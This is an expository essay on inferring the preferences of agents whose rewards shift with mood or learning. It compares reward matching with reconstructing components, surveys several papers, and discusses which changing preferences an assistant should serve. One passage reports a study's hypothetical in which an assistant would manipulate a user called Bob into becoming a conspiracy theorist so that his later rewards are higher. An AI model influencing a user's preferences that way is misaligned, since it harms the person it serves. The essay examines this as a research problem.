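The algorithm never overestimated the number of switches. With little data, the margin of error around each choice probability is wide, and a history with fewer switches fits within it. But eight million trajectories is about 40,000 times as many as Ashwood and colleagues had for each group of mice. Most of the data is used to estimate a separate policy for each of the 50 steps.

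The same paper presents a second method, which looks for a reward sequence that combines as few maps as possible, without assuming that the weights change gradually. It tested this method by learning rewards on one grid and predicting behaviour on two others, one with added walls and one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour, where higher is better:

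| Prediction from | Added walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few-maps method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic method of Ashwood and colleagues | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The few-maps method came closest to the true reward on both grids. But on the grid with added walls, the dynamic method did worse than a fixed reward, and both did worse than copying the old policy. The comparison favoured the few-maps method, because the dynamic method doesn't scale well and had to use far fewer demonstrations. Even so, allowing the reward to change doesn't guarantee better predictions in a new environment.

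### Agents that are still learning

The methods above would probably misread an agent whose preferences are fixed but who is still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model the learning explicitly. Their agent starts by estimating every action's value at zero, chooses by the softmax formula, and updates its estimates after each trajectory. The observer knows the update rule and uses it to work out, for each candidate reward, what the agent would have learned so far and how probable the agent's next choices would then be.

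Suppose one button usually gives an apple and another a banana. The agent presses a button at random and gets an apple. If apples are worth 1 to it and bananas −1, and it takes this one experience at face value, it presses the same button again with probability 73% when β = 1. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 27%. The second press therefore gives the observer information about the agent's taste. This works even if both buttons give either fruit half the time, because the agent doesn't know that yet. An agent that did know would press each button equally often, so its presses would reveal nothing about its taste.

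Observing a learner can also resolve ambiguity that potential shaping leaves open. Giles and Chan constructed a small environment with four possible rewards, all of which led an experienced agent to the same policy, so experienced agents gave no information about which reward was true. After 500 trajectories from a learner with β = 5, however, the probability of the true reward approached 1. This happens because a beginner compares actions it has tried with untried ones that it still values at zero. If shaping raises every reward in a state by 2, the first action the beginner tries there looks better than the rest, so the beginner tends to repeat it. The observer can use this only if it knows the beginner's initial estimates.

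On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner was more informative about the reward than the experienced agent when choices were noisy (β = 2), and less informative when they were not (β = 10). Mistaking a learner for an experienced agent, or the reverse, did more harm. After 181 trajectories, an observer who made this mistake gave the true reward a probability only slightly above 4%, the chance level. Giles and Chan report that getting the details of the learning rule wrong usually did much less harm.

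*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn without knowing the updating rule. Its results are purely theoretical. One kind of learner it considers is *no-regret*, meaning that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. The observer can find a nearly optimal action for this learner by assuming that the learner's most recent action is best. But the observer can't generally learn how much the learner values the other actions, because a learner that always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good.

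The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax formula, using estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can count how often the learner takes each action and take logarithms, much as for a matched reward. If the learner's total error after $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the observer's average error tends to zero. The guarantee is weak when the learner takes some actions very rarely.

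The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the agent's early mistakes as errors that eventually average out, so they need few assumptions about how it learns. But in problems with several states, they recover only the Q-values, up to a constant in each state. Potential shaping changes exactly these constants, so the reward remains ambiguous. Giles and Chan's observer can remove this ambiguity, but has to know much more about the learner.

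### Combining conflicting preferences

Armstrong's post *Full toy model for preference learning* addresses what to do with an agent's components once the observer has them, which none of the methods above covers. Its example is a robot that sorts red cubes ("rubes") and blue eggs ("bleggs") from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has many *partial preferences*, each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as a rube in the right bin and the same rube in the wrong one. The weight it gives each preference varies with how somebody phrases the question.

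The post combines these preferences with a formula from *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Each preference specifies how far apart two outcomes should be, and the formula chooses the utility function whose differences are closest to these, as measured by squared error. Suppose the robot has three preferences about a rube, and all three count equally. If the floor has a utility of 0, the best compromise gives the rube bin 7 and the blegg bin −2:

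| Comparison | Stated weight | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rube bin over blegg bin | 10 | 9 |
| Rube bin over floor | 6 | 7 |
| Floor over blegg bin | 1 | 2 |

The formula also gives an answer when preferences are circular. If the person who chose between the report, the website and the article gives each preference the same weight, all three jobs get the same utility.

Some answers are less sensible. The robot dislikes seeing bleggs move along the belt, but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one elsewhere, so the procedure gives those two groups of situations the same average utility. This makes some positions on the belt better than the floor, a preference the robot never expressed. Armstrong admits that the result is odd and adds *meta-preferences*, the robot's preferences about its own preferences. One, that only the bins should matter, reduces the weights of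 the belt preferences to zero. Another moves the weights for rubes and bleggs closer together.

Like matching a reward to behaviour, this procedure produces a single utility function for an inconsistent agent, but it uses different information. Suppose the robot is clumsy and drops 40% of rubes into the wrong bin. With λ = 1, a matched reward would reproduce these mistakes by giving the right bin an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The combined utility would still give the right bin an advantage of 9. However, an observer can't test the combined utility against the robot's behaviour, as they could a matched reward, because it doesn't predict that behaviour.

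The procedure also assumes that the observer already has the components, with weights on a common scale. Behaviour alone may not supply such a scale, as in the example of the student's two moods, so Armstrong's robot gives the weights in its answers. A commenter objected that people unknowingly make systematic errors when they answer surveys, such as using a scale inconsistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude. Armstrong invented the robot and its weights because he couldn't find a suitable machine-learning agent to use as an example.

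### Checks against the truth

Among these studies, the one on labyrinth mice shows the clearest improvement on real held-out behaviour. The evidence that a method can recover the true components comes only from simulations, where the researchers wrote the rewards themselves and usually gave the observer the right kind of model. When the model is wrong, the inferences can fail quickly, as with Peysakhovich's agents and Giles and Chan's learners.

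Brain activity could provide an independent check on rewards inferred from the behaviour of real animals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared them with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical related to reward. The correlation between the average inferred and measured values was around 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The comparison also tested a single distribution of rewards rather than separate motives.

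The two groups of labyrinth mice offer another partial check, since the water map appeared only for the thirsty ones. But only the thirsty mice had a water port, so this comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from that of the port. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the port and letting some of the thirsty mice drink before they entered the maze. If the water map represents a real motive, its initial weight should be lower for the mice that drank, while the map itself should stay the same.

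## When matching behaviour is the better aim, and when it is not

Researchers can rarely check a reconstruction of a real agent's components against the truth. An observer might therefore do better to leave the components alone and match the agent's behaviour. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The observer has a record of what the agent did, and nothing else.
2. Some fixed reward reproduces the agent's average behaviour.
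3. The record doesn't determine the agent's components.
4. An imitator with the same occupancy measure as the agent earns the same expected total under every fixed reward, including the reward of each component.

If all four are true, an observer who wants an imitator to do as well as the agent doesn't need to know which components are real, because the imitator matches the agent's performance on each of them.

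The first premise is a simplification, since an observer can sometimes ask the agent about its mood or find an outside signal of it. The second follows from the existence theorem if the agent has an averaged policy and sometimes takes each action. The third is true of most records, although an observer who watches the agent repeatedly in one mood can learn how it behaves in that mood. A record doesn't determine the matched reward either, but an observer who works only in the original environment can use any of the matched rewards.

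### Equal frequencies and equal totals

The fourth premise takes one line to prove. An agent's expected total under a reward $r$ is

$$J_r = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Only $d$ depends on the agent's behaviour, so the totals are equal whether $r$ is the reward of one of the agent's moods or a reward the agent never had.

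Suppose the match is only approximate, and the imitator's occupancy measure is $e$. The totals then differ by the sum of $r(s,a)\,(d(s,a) - e(s,a))$. If no reward is larger in size than $R$, this is at most $R$ times the summed difference between $d$ and $e$. Discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is often easier to work with shares of the total, $\mu = (1-\gamma)d$ and $\nu = (1-\gamma)e$. The bound is then

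$$|J_r(\mu) - J_r(\nu)| \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} |\mu(s,a) - \nu(s,a)|$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, if the absolute differences in the shares sum to 0.01, the total discounted reward changes by at most 1, out of a maximum of 100.

The bound allows for the worst possible reward, so the actual difference is often much smaller. In an earlier example, the reward depended only on whether the student worked. The predicted number of working days was right, but the predicted share of days at the library was 71.8% instead of 60%. The entries for staying, going and browsing are each wrong by about 0.12, for a total of 0.35. No discounting is needed here, and the largest number in the idle mood's reward is 1.386, so the bound is 0.49. The actual difference under that reward is 0.13.

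Closely matching the averaged policy's action probabilities in every state is a weaker guarantee than closely matching its occupancy measure. If the imitator's action probabilities differ from the averaged policy's by a total of ε in each state, its early errors can take it to different states, so the occupancy measures may differ by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on the difference in total reward then includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that bound is 100, which is too large to be useful. Anyone testing an imitator should therefore check how often it reaches each state, as well as what it does there.

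### Fit to the current mood

The guarantee covers fixed rewards, but the student's reward changes with their mood. In the diligent mood, the reward is −0.105 for going to the library and 2.197 for working. If this reward applied every day, the student would average 0.6 × (−0.105) + 0.435 × 2.197 = 0.893, and so would an imitator that follows the averaged policy. Under the idle reward, both would average −1.245.

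The result is different if each day counts according to the mood the student is in on that day:

| | Diligent days | Idle days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.685 | −0.404 | 0.640 |
| Imitator that can't see the mood | 0.893 | −1.245 | −0.176 |

The imitator goes to the library and works as often as the student does, but often on the wrong days. Without the entropy bonus, it would do better to stay at home every day, which is worth 0. Including the bonus raises the student's average to 1.330 and the imitator's to 0.850, so the imitator beats staying at home but still falls well short of the student.

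With two equally likely moods, D and I, the shortfall has a simple formula. The student earns the average of $d_D \cdot r_D$ and $d_I \cdot r_I$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The imitator earns the average occupancy measure times the average reward. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(d_D - d_I)\cdot(r_D - r_I)$$

For the student, this is about 0.82. It is never negative if the agent is soft-optimal in each mood with the same λ. It is large when the agent's behaviour and preferences both differ a lot between moods.

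An observer can recover part of the shortfall without inferring the student's moods. Suppose, as before, that the student gets up early on 80% of diligent days and 20% of idle ones. An imitator that uses one averaged policy for early days and another for late days gets 0.118 on average instead of −0.176, which closes 36% of the gap. This is still behaviour matching, but the state now includes whether the student got up early.

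### Starting the day somewhere else

A matched reward can fail in a new setting, as in the earlier example of a friend who takes the student to the library every morning. The reward predicts that the student will work on 72.5% of days, but the true figure is 55%. The prediction is too high because the reward for working reflects ordinary visits, when the student is usually in a diligent mood, whereas the friend brings the student equally often in both moods.

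Refitting the reward would correct the prediction. An observer who recorded the student's behaviour during these visits would infer a reward for working of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, instead of 0.969, even though neither mood has changed. The inferred reward depends partly on what the student wants and partly on which moods led to the recorded library visits.

An observer with the correct two moods would have predicted 55% from the start. With the three-mood decomposition, the observer could have predicted anything from 43.5% to 83.5%, depending on what they guessed about the stay-at-home mood. That prediction could be up to 11.5 points too low or 28.5 points too high. The matched reward is off by 17.5 points, so a wrong decomposition can predict better or worse than no decomposition.

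The matched reward did better when the library removed its magazines, with an error of about 4 points. The student makes that decision at home, where the two moods are equally common both before and after the change. A forecaster should therefore check whether a change will alter the mix of moods in which the agent reaches a state.

### The Lucas critique

Copying the student's policy is open to the Lucas critique, the warning that people may change their decision rules when their circumstances change. Matching the reward avoids this problem only if the reward itself stays the same, so that the observer can use it to work out a new policy for the new circumstances.

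Suppose the library starts giving out a voucher for each day of work, worth 1 to the student in either mood. The predictions are:

| Prediction from | Days on which the student works |
|---|---|
| Copy of the old policy | 43.5% |
| Matched reward | 68% |
| The two original moods | 53% |

If the student really has the two moods, the copied policy is closer to the truth than the matched reward, even though it ignores the voucher.

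The matched reward describes a student who is nearly undecided each morning, so a small incentive has a large effect. The real student is rarely undecided. They already work on 81% of diligent days, which leaves little room for improvement, and on idle days they are so reluctant to work that the voucher seldom changes their mind.

Let $p$ be the probability of a working day. With λ = 1, a small incentive $x$ raises $p$ by about $p(1-p)x$. For the matched reward, $p(1-p)$ is 0.435 × 0.565 = 0.246, but its average over the two moods is only 0.105. The difference, 0.141, is the variance of $p$ between moods. Because a variance can't be negative, a matched reward never understates the effect of a small incentive in a setting like this one, where actions have certain outcomes and the incentive is worth the same in every mood. The overstatement grows as the moods differ more.

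The matched reward that gives every state a value of zero is no better than a copied policy when the transitions change. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make a similar choice by treating the agent as myopic.

### What an observer can rule out

An observer who doesn't trust any particular prediction may still be able to give a range. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask when past behaviour is enough to rule out an action in a new environment. They assume the agent maximises a single utility, which the observer can see, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old environment. The observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works more generally.

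In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Its developers want to know which one it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain value. In the old data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. The first treatment worked for all of them and the second for half, a difference equal to 20% of all patients.

The data don't show what the system predicts for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. If it predicts that only the second treatment would work for them, the second is ahead by 60 − 20 = 40 points, but if it predicts that only the first would work, the first is ahead by 60 + 20 = 80. The developers therefore can't rule out either choice. They could rule out the second treatment only if the first one's lead among patients already at the new value were larger than 60 points, the share of patients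 who weren't at that value.

The 40-point range for the student whose friend takes them to the library has the same explanation, since the student would otherwise have stayed at home on 40% of days. If the trip doesn't affect what they do on other days, the range holds whatever their moods are. For a student who went on 98% of days anyway, the range would be only 2 points wide. An observer can calculate the width from the averaged policy alone.

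Bellot and colleagues prove that seeing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. They also prove that past behaviour can't rule out any action if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed and the observer doesn't know what the agent believes the change is.

Assuming that the observer can see the agent's utility is generous, since inverse reinforcement learning treats that utility as unknown. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption in one example, where the system pursues its own measure of a patient's health instead of the recorded one. If the system counts at least 90% of recorded successes as successes, the possible lead of the second treatment rises from 40 to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the data don't constrain the system's choice at all. An agent with shifting preferences is harder still, because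 the observer can be wrong about more than one utility.

### How accurate the components need to be

The components may be worth looking for even if we can't identify them exactly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, offer some evidence that a rough model can be enough. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. In one set of tests, the people faced 20 randomly generated problems with ten states each, and an observer had to work out which of 64 possible rewards each person had.

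An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy sometimes made a worse estimate than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the initial probabilities. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed only noise.

Some biases made the reward easier to infer, if the observer modelled them correctly. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether they prefer a high or a low speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference.

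These results come from simulated people, each with one fixed reward and one bias, so they may not extend to preferences that shift with mood. They do show that it is dangerous to treat a reward that matches a person's behaviour as their real reward, because this assumes that every inconsistency is noise. They don't count against using such a reward to reproduce behaviour.

### When lapses look like wishes

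A matched reward treats everything the agent does as something it wants to do, to a degree that depends on how often the agent does it. Matching therefore gave a naive gym member a reward for buying memberships. It similarly gave Peysakhovich's dieter, whose two systems disagreed about donuts, a liking for donuts.

This is harmless if the observer adds the noise back and only predicts behaviour. But a helper would normally look for the best plan, which can be very different from the typical one. The student's matched reward makes a day of work worth 0.084 more than a day at home, so a helper that maximised it would send the student to work every day. Judged by each day's mood, this plan averages −0.18, as calculated earlier. A helper that knew the moods could send the student to work on diligent days and leave them at home on idle ones, for an average of 1.05, compared with the 0.64 the student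 averages alone.

The recommendation also depends on how often the student takes each action, which has little to do with the student's interests. When each action's outcome is certain, the best plan under a matched reward is to always do what the agent already does most often, so a helper would advise a person who usually gives in to temptation to give in every time. The student works on 43.5% of days and stays at home on 40%. If idle moods were slightly more common, staying at home would be the most frequent choice, and the helper would recommend it every day.

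### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

Behavioural economists commonly try to correct for the lapses and recover what the person would choose without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In their view, it assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology only interferes with this agent's choices. They argue that there is no psychological evidence for such an agent.

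In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Being hungry now is not a good reason to want a chocolate bar next week, but this doesn't settle whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the right choice.

Better reasoning might not settle it either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine him with the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. This Joe knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but may still find neither better overall. If so, he makes no mistake by following his inclination to take the one at the front. Removing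 all of Joe's mistakes would not guarantee a consistent preference.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The student's idle days could be mistakes too if, for example, the student wrongly believed the library was closed. The idle days would be more like Joe's choice if the student valued rest more on some days than on others.

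Infante and colleagues don't object to *regularising* inconsistent choices, which means fitting them to a consistent model without claiming that the person really has those preferences. They compare this to taking an economic model in which everyone has one home and applying it to someone who has two. The economist has to pick one, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where the person truly lives. Similarly, matching a reward to someone's behaviour doesn't show that they really have those preferences. An economist can choose between regularised models only by considering their purpose. Agreement with how often the person made each choice in the past is a good reason to choose a model for forecasting, but not for deciding what is good for them.

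The dispute is still open. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attributed to him. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that economists can defend correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent if they appeal to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also rejects the objection from inner agents. An essay on the LSE blog site sides with Infante and colleagues on the main point, suggesting that people may balance the same desires in different but equally permissible ways on different occasions, so an economist should need specific evidence before calling any of these choices a mistake.

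Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) report in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that there is no consensus on how to make such inferences, and argue that theorists should state the values they rely on. It seems right that helpers should state theirs too. It may be reasonable to hold that the student's real preference is the diligent one, but that is a judgement about the student that an algorithm could not find in the record.

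In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic difficulty that a reward function may be the wrong way to represent what a person values. A reward that depends only on the current state can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the state records that the person made one. A single number also implies that any two options are comparable. But someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better without finding them equal.

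They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, and a reward leaves the reasons out. The student might stay at home to rest, or to look after a sick relative. Both reasons could produce the same record and the same matched reward, but the student would need different help in each case. The objection also applies to component reconstruction, because a separate reward for each mood still leaves out the reasons.

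Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. For a general assistant, they propose standards of good assistance that the people affected could agree on. They also suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. That could help separate people's mistakes from what they want, but it is another normative assumption.

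### Which of the changing preferences should count

Even an observer who knew every component would have to decide how much each should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under all of the rewards the person could come to have. The student's problem is ambiguous because the diligent reward favours working every day and the idle reward favours staying at home.

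The assistant may also change the person's reward. In another of their examples, the assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing gives him a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing gives him 100. An assistant that adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them will convert him if at least three steps remain. Using only his initial reward prevents this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it gives the assistant an incentive to keep him one.

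Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Reward that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's reward at each moment | Can favour making the person easier to please |
| Final | The reward the person ends up with | Allows any influence that the person later approves of |
| Initial | The reward the person starts with | Can prevent the person from changing their mind |
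| Natural shifts | The rewards the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person to improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The reward at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The current reward, for one step only | Can still favour influence, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | One reward chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
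| Unambiguous desirability | All of them | May allow only inaction |

They also point out that the mathematics may not determine the right choice. If the story about Bob changes so that the influence seems good for him, the formal problem stays the same, but people may reverse their judgement.

A helper that maximises a matched reward is in effect using a privileged reward, but one that nobody has chosen as correct. Of the eight objectives, unambiguous desirability is the most cautious when helping someone whose preferences conflict. It requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward the person might have.

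For the student, doing nothing is worth 0.893 under the diligent reward and −1.245 under the idle one. If an assistant could tell which trips would end in browsing and persuaded the student to stay at home on those days, the student would still work on 43.5% of days. This plan would be worth 0.910 and −1.069, so it beats doing nothing under both rewards and passes the test. More generally, a plan with no browsing passes if the student works on between about 43% and 51% of days. Working more than that makes the plan worse than doing nothing under the idle reward, and working less makes it worse under the diligent one.

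Unlike averaging the two rewards, this test compares plans under only one reward at a time, so the observer doesn't need to put the moods on a common scale, which behaviour can't reveal. But the observer does need to know the reward for every mood, because a plan that passes for two moods might fail for a third that the observer has missed. The test can also be too strict, as in Bob's case, where doing nothing is the only plan that passes.

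### Choosing by purpose

Behaviour matching is usually the better aim for imitation or forecasting in the same setting. It requires the fewest assumptions, and errors in the occupancy measure directly limit errors in the total of any quantity that adds up from step to step. The quantity of interest should be of this kind, and the record should cover many changes of mood. If timing also matters, the observer should first try adding recent actions or a signal of the mood to the state.

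To forecast behaviour in a new setting, an observer should compare the predictions of the matched reward, the copied policy and any component model with independent support. If the predictions agree, there is no need to choose between the models. If they disagree, the observer should report the range and favour the component model only if there is evidence for its components beyond their fit to the old record.

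An intervention, such as a voucher or a new tax, changes the setting to alter behaviour. A matched reward is particularly risky here because it tends to exaggerate the effect of an incentive. The better aim is to reconstruct the components, and the best evidence is a trial. Two months with the voucher would usually be enough to tell whether the student works on 53% of days or 68%.

A helper acting on the agent's behalf needs to know the components and have a view about which of them should count. It should ask the agent first, ideally when the agent is in different moods. Until this is settled, the helper should make only changes that are improvements under every component it knows of.
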